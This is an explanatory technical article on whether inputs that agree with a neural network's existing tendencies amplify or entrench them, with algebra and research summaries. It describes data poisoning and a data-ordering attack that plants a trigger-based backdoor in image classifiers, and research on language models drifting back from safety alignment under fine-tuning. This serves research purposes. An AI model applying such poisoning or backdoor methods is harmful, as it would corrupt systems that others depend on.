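# Whether trained neural networks can be steered by inputs that reinforce what they already hold

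## What it means to reinforce a pattern in a trained network

A trained neural network is more likely to produce some outputs than others. A language model completes a familiar question with a familiar answer, and an image classifier puts the same label on most photographs of the same dog. To reinforce such a pattern is to strengthen it by feeding the network inputs that agree with it. One practical concern is that an outsider who could not reverse a model's tendencies might still be able to strengthen them. Another is that a model given many inputs that agree with its existing patterns might become harder to correct. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem in computer security, image recognition and the study of language models, and they sometimes use the same terms to mean different things.

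### Weights, probabilities and loss

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text converted to numbers, to produce a score for each possible output. The scores depend on the input and on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers used in the arithmetic. A large language model has billions of weights. A last step, called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

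Suppose a model must answer a question with either A or B. If its score for A is 2.2 higher than its score for B, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Over many random draws from these probabilities, about nine answers in ten will be A, whether or not A is correct.

Training sets a network's weights. In the most common form, an engineer supplies examples, each with the desired answer (the label), and a formula called the training loss measures how badly the model does on them. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. The A/B model has a loss of about 0.11 on an example labelled A and about 2.3 on one labelled B. The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss most quickly (mathematicians give it the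 opposite sign). Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, then repeats with the next batch of examples. The size of the step depends partly on the learning rate, a number the engineer picks.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a training stage, in which a model learns its weights, from a deployment stage, in which people run it on new inputs. The weights stay fixed during ordinary deployment. Training can resume through fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task or domain.

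The distinction between training a network and giving it an input is slightly less clear for language models, because the text in a model's context can change its answers a great deal without changing its weights. If a prompt contains ten worked examples, the model will often follow their pattern on the eleventh. Once the examples are removed, the model gives the same probabilities as before, unless someone has saved the text and either shows it to the model again or trains the model on it.

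### Deciding in advance what the model holds

A held pattern is a response or association to which a model already gives substantial probability, and a confirming input is one that agrees with it. The safest way to establish that a model holds a pattern is to measure its probabilities before it receives the input. For the A/B model, A is the held pattern, so a document arguing for A is a confirming input. The same document would be a contrary input for a model that gave A a probability of 0.1.

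Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) showed in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that this earlier probability helps predict the effects of training. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords such as "vermilion" or "haggis", and trained language models on each text separately. Before training, they measured the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text. Afterwards, they measured how far the word had leaked into the model's answers to other questions on the same theme. For example, a model trained on a fanciful sentence tying vermilion to joy later suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water. Across three families of models, such leakage was common when the keyword's earlier probability was below about one in a thousand, and slight when it was higher.

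So text that a model already finds likely seems to disturb its other answers little, but this is far from a finding about patterns the model already holds. A keyword with a probability of 0.01 counts as unsurprising by this threshold, yet that is too low to say the model favours it. The experiment also measured leakage, not whether a favoured answer became harder to dislodge.

The probability also depends on the wording of the question and on a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before the softmax. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had to use a temperature of 3.3 to make the probabilities from one of Google's Gemma models match how often it was right. At that temperature, the A/B model's lead of 2.2 would give A a probability of about 0.66 instead of 0.9. A before-and-after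 comparison is therefore meaningful only if the question and the temperature stay the same.

### A changed answer, amplification and entrenchment

Suppose someone gives the A/B model an input favouring A, and the next answer is A. That alone shows very little, since A was already the likely answer. Even if the probability of A rises to 0.99, the increase may last only while the input is in the context. A change in the current answer is the easiest effect to produce and measure.

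Amplification is a measured rise in the strength of a held pattern after exposure or training. A claim about lasting influence requires measuring this rise later, on a new question and without the confirming input. Sun and colleagues divide the probability after training by the probability before. This ratio suits rare words but can understate the change in a held pattern, because a probability of 0.9 can grow by a factor of at most 1.11. A move from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a ratio of only 1.1, yet it cuts the B answers from one in ten to one in a hundred and requires the score gap to more than double, from 2.2 to 4.6.

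Entrenchment means that the pattern becomes harder to change through later training. To test for it, an experimenter could take two copies of the A/B model, train one on extra examples labelled A, then train both on examples labelled B and count how many it takes before B becomes the more likely answer. If the first copy needs more, the pattern may be entrenched, or that copy may simply have started at 0.99 and had further to move. A stricter test would bring both copies to the same probability of A before starting the correction. In principle, a pattern can become more probable without becoming entrenched, or become entrenched without becoming more probable. A model might answer A almost always and still switch after a few corrections, or its probability of A might stay at 0.9 while the pattern becomes harder to correct.

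Published work often doesn't distinguish amplification from entrenchment. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) write in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a classifier trained on its own mistaken guesses grows more confident in them, which is amplification, and tends to resist new changes, which is entrenchment. Their experiments measure classification error, which is only indirect evidence of either.

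### Ways to push a model towards A

An outsider who wants the A/B model to favour A still more has several routes.

- A prompt. The outsider puts text supporting A in the context, such as an argument, a set of examples or a record of the model's own earlier answer. The weights do not change.

- A labelled example. Someone with access to training adds the question with the label A. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make A likelier, though by less than an example labelled B would move them the other way.

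- A vote. The outsider asks the same question several times and keeps the majority answer. With five independent draws from the A/B model, A wins about 99.1% of the time. The model itself is exactly as it was, unless someone goes on to train it on the winning answer.

- A reward. In reinforcement learning a model produces an answer, receives a score for it, and training makes high-scoring answers likelier. An outsider who can influence the scores, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up button, can reward A whenever it appears, which is most of the time.

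- Data the model wrote itself. The outsider collects the model's answers and puts them into later training data. A plain sample carries the same nine-to-one split as the model, so a systematic push towards A generally requires someone, or some filter, to throw B answers away.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a fixed model give a wrong answer. The classic case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. As Vassilev and colleagues define it, poisoning requires only that an adversary control part of the training data. The planted examples therefore need not contradict what the model holds, although attackers have usually wanted to install something new.

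A pseudo-label is a model's own guess used in training as if it were the correct answer. Engineers use pseudo-labels when they have many examples but few human labels. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs affect the data that it, or its successor, later learns from. Pseudo-labelling is a small feedback loop within one training run. A larger loop forms when a recommendation system learns from people's clicks on its own recommendations.

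### The comparison with human confirmation bias

Much of this research borrows the term "confirmation bias" from psychology. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review, defines it as the "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial" to beliefs or expectations a person already has. The best-known demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested only more successive even numbers. Every test came back positive, so they did not discover a broader rule such as "any increasing numbers." Nickerson stresses that people do this even when they have no stake in the answer.

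The comparison works best for language models that choose their own evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Wason's puzzle to eleven models and measured the ratio of tests that contradicted a model's current guess to tests that fitted it. All eleven favoured tests that fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a ratio of 0.66, found the rule in 73% of games, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, had a ratio of 0.15 and found it in 21%. Prompts that steered the models towards counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The habit of one-sided searching is clear, but a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower, and switching on a model's reasoning mode raised success without raising the share of contradicting tests.

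The evidence is less clear on how models weigh information that someone else supplies. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models a sequence of facts about invented objects, so that memorised knowledge could not help. Nearly all the models were more accurate on facts that supported their last answer than on facts that defeated it. Several correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion.

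Kumaran and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Their models answered a two-way question about a city's latitude, received advice attributed to another model of stated accuracy, and answered again. The Gemma model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when the experimenters hid it. But the models also gave contrary advice far more weight than agreeing advice, which departs from the rules of probability and is the reverse of what human confirmation bias predicts. The two studies used different tasks, and a model may well keep its conclusion in a logic exercise yet abandon it when another source contradicts it.

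Under the rules of probability, agreement and disagreement do not warrant equal changes in confidence. Suppose the A/B model's 0.9 probability for A accurately reflects its confidence, and it receives advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to about 0.95 if the adviser picks A and falls to about 0.79 if the adviser picks B. A fair reasoner therefore moves roughly twice as far on the contrary advice. A small response to confirming evidence doesn't show bias in either direction unless it differs from the response that the evidence warranted.

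The analogy becomes misleading when applied to training. In human experiments, the bias appears as a difference in learning rates. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had people choose repeatedly between two options and showed them what each would have paid. Participants adjusted their expectations more after outcomes that supported their choice than after those that counted against it.

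Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, found the same pattern in Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, when it gambled on slot machines described in its prompt. The fitted learning rate was 0.87 when a payout was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. At those rates, an estimated payout of 25 cents would rise to about 47 cents after a 50-cent win but fall only to 22.5 cents after a loss. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt implied that someone else was choosing.

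All of that happened in the context, with fixed weights. Plain gradient descent has no such asymmetry. It applies the same learning rate to every example, whichever answer the label supports, and a confirming label leaves less error to correct. A network can favour patterns it has already learned, but not by seeking out data that supports them, because the engineers, or the system they built, choose its training data.

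In image recognition, "confirmation bias" usually means a fault in the training data. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, applied the term to a network that generates its own training targets. If those targets are given too much weight, the network learns to agree with them at the expense of learning from the real labels. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) instead defines confirmation bias as a language model's tendency to amplify the framing of a user's prompt. Here the belief being confirmed is the user's, and the model may not have held any such pattern beforehand.

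People who expect a stimulus to hurt tend to feel more pain, which then seems to confirm their expectation. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* argues that distorted perception alone only slows the return to accuracy, because the real stimulus keeps correcting the estimate. For a false expectation to survive or grow, the person must also learn less from experiences that contradict it. A network training on its own pseudo-labels can sustain an error without this reduced learning, because the unlabelled examples provide no real outcomes to contradict it. Any correction has to come from true labels that the engineers mix in.

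## How much a confirming example changes the weights

How much a confirming example changes a network's weights depends on the learning rule. An answer of A has a different effect depending on whether someone else wrote it as a label, the model sampled it from its own probabilities, or it earned a reward. With two possible answers, a few lines of algebra give the size of each effect.

The model gives A and B the scores a and b, and the softmax turns these into a probability p for A, with ln p = a − ln(e^a + e^b). If a rises by a tiny amount, ln(e^a + e^b) rises by p times that amount, so ln p rises by 1 − p times the change in a. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p when the label is A, so gradient descent raises the score of A in proportion to 1 − p. When the label is B, the loss is −ln(1 − p), and the same steps give −p. We call this number, 1 − p or −p, the push on A. The score of B gets an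 equal push in the opposite direction, and the learning rate scales both.

### Five learning rules compared

An outside label of A gives a push of 1 − p. In the A/B model, where p is 0.9, that push is 0.1, whereas a label of B would give a push of −0.9.

Suppose instead that the model samples the label from its own probabilities. It draws A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected push is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero for every p. The result holds for any number of answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses it in an analysis of reward-based training.

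Pseudo-labelling usually takes the model's top answer rather than a random draw, which is the simplest case of sharpening. When A is on top, the push is 1 − p, the same as if an outsider had written the label, and when B is on top it is −p. Many versions also discard examples on which the model is unsure. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) writes the loss with a confidence threshold, which the FixMatch method sets at 0.95. With two answers, that would limit the size of the push to 0.05. FixMatch gets around this limit by taking the label from a lightly altered copy of an image and training on a heavily altered copy, for which the network may give that label a much lower probability.

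In training with rewards, the model samples an answer and the training program multiplies the usual update by the reward. If A earns 1, B earns 0, and the model gives A with probability p, then sampling A contributes 1 − p, and the expected update is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An attacker who controls only the rewards therefore has little influence over an answer that the model almost never gives.

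GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason, has the model answer the same question several times. It then normalises the rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. In a large group of answers, subtracting the average does not change the expected push, because the expected push from a constant reward is zero. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing the expected push of p(1 − p) by it leaves √(p(1 − p)).

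| Source of the signal | Expected push on A | p = 0.001 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside label A | 1 − p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Label drawn from the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's top answer as label | 1 − p if A is on top, −p if B is | −0.001 | ±0.5 (a tie) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Reward for A alone | p(1 − p) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Reward normalised in a large group | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.032 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.099 |

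Engineers choose a different learning rate for each method, so the numbers mean more along a row than down a column.

The zeros in the table depend on keeping every draw. If someone collects the model's own answers, throws away each B and trains on the rest, the push returns to 1 − p. Davis and Recht show that this procedure, called rejection sampling, performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of p, while training on a plain reward does so on p itself and GRPO on something close to the arcsine of √p. On a single question, all three approach a probability of 1 for the rewarded answer, but at different speeds from a given start.

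Rejection sampling also depends on the model producing some A answers to keep. With eight draws per question and p = 0.001, fewer than one batch in a hundred contains an A, so the expected push is about 0.008 instead of 0.999. An outside label doesn't depend on the model's samples, so it is the only entry in the table that acts strongly on an answer the model hardly ever produces.

### Why a nearly certain answer can hardly rise further

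As p, the probability the network gives to A, approaches 1, the push from another A label shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. The softmax also turns a given change in the scores into a smaller change in probability. Repeated A labels keep widening the score gap, but it grows roughly with the logarithm of their number.

Suppose each label moves the two scores directly, by a tenth of the push. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes about 50 labels of A, reaching 0.99 takes about 460 more, and reaching 0.999 takes another 4,500. Labels of B lower p much faster from these high values, because their push is close to −1. About 15 of them bring p from 0.9 back to 0.5, compared with 28 from 0.99 and 40 from 0.999. So the nearly 5,000 confirming labels that raise p from 0.9 to 0.999 add about 24 labels to the correction.

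The confirming labels reduced how often the model answers B from once in ten draws to once in a thousand. But in this small model, the extra resistance comes entirely from the higher starting point. A copy that climbed to 0.999 and came back to 0.9 has the same gap between its two scores as a copy that never left 0.9, and it falls just as fast from there. The labels therefore amplified the model's preference without entrenching it, at least while only the score gap matters.

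The push shrinks as the label's probability rises under the usual loss, but engineers can choose a different loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the push on a labelled answer with probability p as −f′(p)p(1 − p), where f′ is the slope of the loss f(p). The usual loss gives 1 − p, and the paper calls it "prior-averse" because it puts most weight on labels that the model finds unlikely. Using −p as the loss gives p(1 − p), the same as a reward for A alone. The paper calls this loss "prior-leaning", although its push on a label with a probability of 0.9 is slightly smaller than the usual one (0.09 against 0.1). Its main effect is to reduce the push on unlikely labels, which at a probability of 0.001 is about a thousandth of the usual push.

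Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with both losses. On mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the words of the training solutions an average probability of 0.81. After fine-tuning, it averaged 36.5% across five tests with the −p loss and 22.7% with the ordinary one. Keeping the ordinary loss but skipping every word with a probability below 0.2 did about as well, at 38.2%. On medical questions, where the average probability was around 0.5, the two losses performed almost identically. On a type of text puzzle absent from the models' earlier training, where the average probability was near 0.01, the ordinary loss did better. Favoring words a model already finds probable thus helps when the model is mostly right to begin with. But the scores measure only accuracy, and a higher score could come as easily from avoiding damage as from strengthening a pattern the model already held.

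Some rules don't weaken near certainty at all. One of the losses that Li and colleagues compare, based on ln(1 − p), has a push of p. Davis and Recht note that dividing rewards by their variance, instead of their standard deviation, makes the method maximize something close to the log odds of the rewarded answer. The ideal push is then 1 at every value of p. In practice the push is smaller near certainty, because the model often gives the same answer every time. At p = 0.99, a group of eight answers consists entirely of A about 92% of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so the weights don't change. This reduces the expected push to about 0.08. The same effect reduces the push of ordinary GRPO with eight answers to about 0.026 at p = 0.99, a quarter of the figure in the table.

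### Drift, shared weights and the optimiser

The change from self-drawn labels is zero only when averaged over many draws, and a training run contains a limited number of them. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, a single draw pushes the score of A up by 0.1 nine times in ten and down by 0.9 one time in ten. The probability of A therefore ends above or below 0.9 depending on whether the run drew more or fewer A answers than expected.

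These accidents build up if someone repeatedly refits a model to a limited sample of its own output. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene eventually takes over a finite population with no selection in its favour. Suppose each new p is the share of A in n draws from the previous model. The expected share stays at 0.9, but every sequence eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, so 90% of sequences end at 1 and 10% end at 0. With 100 draws per round, the expected value of p(1 − p) halves about every 69 rounds.

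When there are many possible answers, the rare ones usually vanish first, because an answer missing from one sample cannot return in later ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) tracks this loss by counting the distinct words that survive each round of a simple word-sequence model trained on its own text. Patterns the model already holds strongly are therefore more likely to survive drift, but the outcome still depends on chance, and an outsider who only feeds back a fair sample of the model's output can't choose which pattern wins.

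The algebra also leaves out how a push on one answer affects others, which happens because a real network uses the same weights for every input. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, estimate how training on one word changes the probability of a different word in a different text. To a first approximation, the change is the product of the learning rate, the push from the training word, the corresponding push for the observed word, and a measure of how much the two inputs share inside the network. If the pushes conflict, training on one text lowers the probability of the observed word in the other.

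Ren and colleagues measure the strength of an update by squaring its push on each score and adding the results. In the A/B model at p = 0.9, a label of A has a strength of 0.02 and a label of B has 1.62, out of a possible 2. They found that extreme values were common when they trained models on outside text and rare when the text was generated by the models themselves. Skipping updates above 1.5 or 1.8 protected general abilities and lowered scores on the grade-school mathematics the models were learning by at most 2.6 points. Lowering the cutoff to 1.0 also prevented much of the new learning.

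That filter did almost nothing to prevent a slower kind of damage. Mathematics training repeatedly strengthened openings such as "To solve this", and the models gradually became less likely to begin a multiple-choice answer with one of the letters A to D. Teaching the mathematics in a different response format preserved most of the multiple-choice behaviour, and the models still learned the mathematics. So thousands of small updates in one direction can add up, and text that reinforces one of a model's habits may weaken another.

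The size of the change also depends on the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Ren and colleagues derive their formula for plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In a mixed batch, the harder examples keep that average high, so a confirming example has little effect. If nearly all recent examples were confirming, the average would fall and the division would scale their small gradients back up. A long run of confirming examples could therefore move the weights further than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues leave a full account of AdamW to future work.

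### Networks that learn from agreement

The idea that repetition always deepens a pattern fits an older type of network much better. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory made of neurons that are all connected to one another and switch on or off according to the weighted sum of the signals they receive. Each switch lowers a quantity called the energy or leaves it unchanged, so the network settles into a low point. The designer sets the weights so that the stored patterns are the low points, and a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern will usually settle into the original.

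The Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, stores a pattern by strengthening the connection between two neurons that are in the same state in the pattern and weakening it between neurons in opposite states. The change is the same whether or not the network can already recall the pattern. If each storage changes every connection by 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, then both the first and the tenth storage lower the pattern's energy by about N/2.

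*Capacity of strong attractor patterns to model behavioural and cognitive prototypes*, by Edalat, shows that a pattern stored d times stays stable up to a noise level of d, provided the network stores few patterns for its size. The Hebbian rule can normally hold about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, well below the theoretical limit of 2 that *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives for other rules. Edalat proved that a single pattern stored d times remains retrievable at more than d² times the normal load. A pattern stored three times can still be retrieved at over 1.2 patterns per neuron, when none of the patterns stored once can be. Edalat proposes such patterns as models of deeply learned human habits and attachments.

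Even here, the deepening depends on letting the weights grow without limit. Hopfield also considered a version in which each weight must stay between −3 and 3. A weight that reaches either limit can't go past it, but it can still move back. This network keeps its recent memories and gradually loses the old ones.

Adaptive resonance theory, which the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976, makes agreement a condition of learning. Carpenter and Grossberg, in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe a network called ART 1 that compares each input with the stored prototype of a category and suppresses any feature of the input that the prototype lacks. A good enough match produces a stable state called resonance. *Adaptive resonance theory*, an overview of the field, describes resonance as the trigger for fast learning. After a poor match, the network tries another category and leaves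 the first prototype unchanged. Grossberg (2020) presents such learning as a way to avoid problems of deep learning. An input identical to the prototype matches but leaves nothing to suppress, so agreement here permits learning without necessarily strengthening the memory.

Neither result carries over to a network trained by gradient descent on the usual loss. Edalat's d² law depends on every repetition adding the same amount to the weights, but under cross-entropy the addition shrinks with the remaining error. The fiftieth storage of a pattern in a Hopfield network adds as much as the first, whereas an A label at p = 0.99 adds only a fiftieth of what it would at p = 0.5. Resonance differs even more, because gradient descent learns most from the inputs that match worst. Engineers can add a rule that excludes low-confidence examples, such as FixMatch's confidence threshold or Li and colleagues'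 rule of skipping words below 0.2. Even then, the labels that pass change the weights less as the model comes to agree with them.

### Surprising text in real language models

If the size of a weight change depends on error, surprising text should change a language model more than text to which it already assigns a high probability. The vermilion experiments by Sun and colleagues come close to testing this. The researchers used versions of Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma, and Meta's Llama. They inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, and filled the rest of each batch with ordinary instructions or Wikipedia text. The inserted texts covered colours, places, jobs and foods, and ranged from true facts through tall tales to shuffled words.

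The researchers compared eight measurements made before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall loss on it. The keyword's probability best predicted how far the word later spread into unrelated answers. Some of the answers that changed had been highly certain. For instance, a model that had described sand as grey switched to vermilion. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough for the relationship to appear.

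A correlation might reflect something else about strange texts, so Sun and colleagues also changed the keyword's probability directly. They took the 48 texts with the worst spill-over and had Gemini rewrite them to lead up to the keyword through related words. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". This made the keyword much less surprising while keeping the content nearly the same. Median spill-over fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Plain rewording and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced spill-over less.

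This agrees with the direction of the algebra, but the 1 − p push can't explain why spill-over became common only below a keyword probability of about 0.001. The push on a keyword is 0.99999 when its probability is 0.00001 and 0.9 when its probability is 0.1, a difference of only a tenth. The gain in score each keyword needs differs far more. To reach a probability of one half, the rarer keyword must gain about 11.5 on the combined score of its rivals, and the more common one only 2.2. Perhaps the larger gain causes the spill-over. Sun and colleagues checked whether spill-over grew in step with the model's memorisation of the text over the first five updates. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

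They also found that when they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes after training, the models still remembered the text, but median spill-over dropped by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. This makes the puzzle harder, because the changes that stored the text were evidently not the same as those that made its keyword spill over.

The link between the keyword's earlier probability and its spill-over was much weaker when the texts were placed in the prompt and the weights were fixed. The rule that surprise predicts disturbance therefore applies mainly to training, and is little help in predicting what a confirming passage does in a model's context.

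## Why patterns learned first tend to persist

A network can keep an early pattern without more data that supports it. Once the pattern classifies the training examples correctly, the loss on them is small, and so is the gradient that could have led the network to learn something else. The pattern then persists because the network hasn't learned a competing one. This kind of persistence is weaker than entrenchment, because the network might still lose the pattern quickly if trained on examples that contradict it.

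### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one is enough to identify a member. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the rare feature alone produces a score gap no larger than the common feature's gap multiplied by the share of examples that contain the rare one. Suppose that share is 10% and training stops when the common feature alone makes the network 99.99% confident, a gap of about 9.2. The network is then at most 72% confident about an input with only the rare feature.

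They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of training pictures. The trained network correctly classified every test picture altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered pictures, which is worse than guessing. The animals' shapes were visible in every training picture, yet the network had learned to rely on brightness.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, reproduced the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When the crescents interlocked so that no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to pass between the crescents, the network used only horizontal position. Its training loss was almost zero, but the boundary ran so close to the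 points that a small change to an input could change the network's answer. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

As a network fits an example better, that example changes the weights less. Once the network can predict the labels almost with certainty from horizontal position alone, all its weights change very little, including those that could have detected vertical position. Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with two classes and two features. They showed that if learning one feature affects learning the other, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

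Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores so that no single feature can drive the loss to zero. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits that the network had to classify as low or high. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with the penalty scored 68.4%, although the researchers used the test images to tune the settings. When they showed the networks colour without digits, both still followed it and scored 9.4%. The penalty had left the colour rule in place but let the network also learn the digits' shapes.

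In a test of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Gradient starvation is closely related to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simplicity bias helps predict which feature a network will learn first, and starvation offers a reason why the network may not learn others afterwards. Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that if the first feature also works on new data, ignoring the rest can keep the network from memorising chance patterns in the training set.

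Training the network on more digits whose colour matches the label would strengthen the colour rule only slightly and do little to make the network learn shapes. The rule is more likely to persist when digits that contradict it are rare.

### The order of the training data

The order of the training data affects what a network learns, though the feature it learns first need not be the one that appears first in the data. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so training on the same examples in a different order leads to a different network. The difference appears in terms proportional to the square of the learning rate, which are small for one step but can add up over thousands of steps.

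Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this to disrupt training without altering any examples. Their attacker, who controls the software that feeds data to the network, trains a small stand-in model on the same data, ranks the examples by that model's loss on them, and passes them on in a chosen order.

Changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. On the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. A classifier of news articles lost at most about half a percentage point. Sorting individual examples into new batches did far more damage, reducing the image classifiers to near-random guessing in almost every epoch (a pass through the training data) after the first.

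The direction of the ordering made little difference. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 79.1% when batches ran from low loss to high, starting with examples the stand-in model already fitted, and 79.7% when they ran from high to low. Showing the network well-fitted examples first therefore gave the attacker no special advantage. The damage seems to come from abandoning random sampling, which gradient descent relies on to make each batch roughly representative.

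Using low-to-high batches in only the tenth epoch still lowered performance by 3% at epoch 100. In another version of the attack, the attacker picked ordinary photographs whose combined gradient resembled that of images carrying a trigger, a visual pattern meant to force a particular answer. When the attacker had access to the network, 91% of images with a flag-like trigger received the attacker's label, compared with about 10% under normal training. Without access, the figure was 56%. A trigger of white stripes worked much less well. This version repeats some photographs and omits others, so it changes more than the order.

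An attacker needs deep access to the training system to do any of this. The batch-order attack was much weaker when the researchers drew new batches in every epoch before reordering them, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 1.6 points. All these networks were small and trained from scratch, so the results don't establish how much order matters for a large language model.

### Elasticity in language models

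Language models first learn from a very large amount of general text, in a stage called pretraining. A much shorter stage, called alignment, then teaches them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

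Ji and colleagues base their theory on data compression. A model that gives the next word a probability p can encode that word in −log₂ p bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter code. They treat a model of limited size as a single code for several datasets. This code reflects an average of the datasets, weighted by size. When a small new dataset is added, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The fit to a pretraining set a thousand times larger than the alignment set would worsen about a thousandth as much. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

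The theorem assumes that the datasets follow a particular statistical distribution, and it describes a model trained on all of them combined, so the order of training plays no part. It therefore concerns the amount of data and doesn't identify anything that would act on the weights after pretraining ends. During ordinary fine-tuning, only the fine-tuning examples produce gradients.

To test for resistance to alignment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points in its fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the loss also depends on how predictable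 the target answers are, and because the later copy had already passed through the earlier copy's state during fine-tuning.

The other effect, rebound, is a model's rapid return towards its pretrained behaviour when it is then trained in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first kind of training started with higher scores and fell faster, and the fall slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of the TinyLlama model with more pretraining.

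Much of this would happen without any pull toward what the model learned first. Contrary labels cause the largest updates when the model is nearly certain of its answer, so in the A/B model a stronger preference for A would fall faster at first and more slowly later, whatever its source.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a more general version of this explanation. It splits each fine-tuning update into a driving force from the new labels and a rebound force from the model's current probabilities. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the new labels are half A and half B. Gradient descent subtracts the model's probabilities from the label average of 0.5 each, which pushes A's score by −0.4 and B's by +0.4, so the gap between them shrinks. The same would happen if the model had only recently learned to prefer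 A. In this account, the rebound depends on what the model now favours and on how its weights connect different inputs, with no separate term for the pretraining data.

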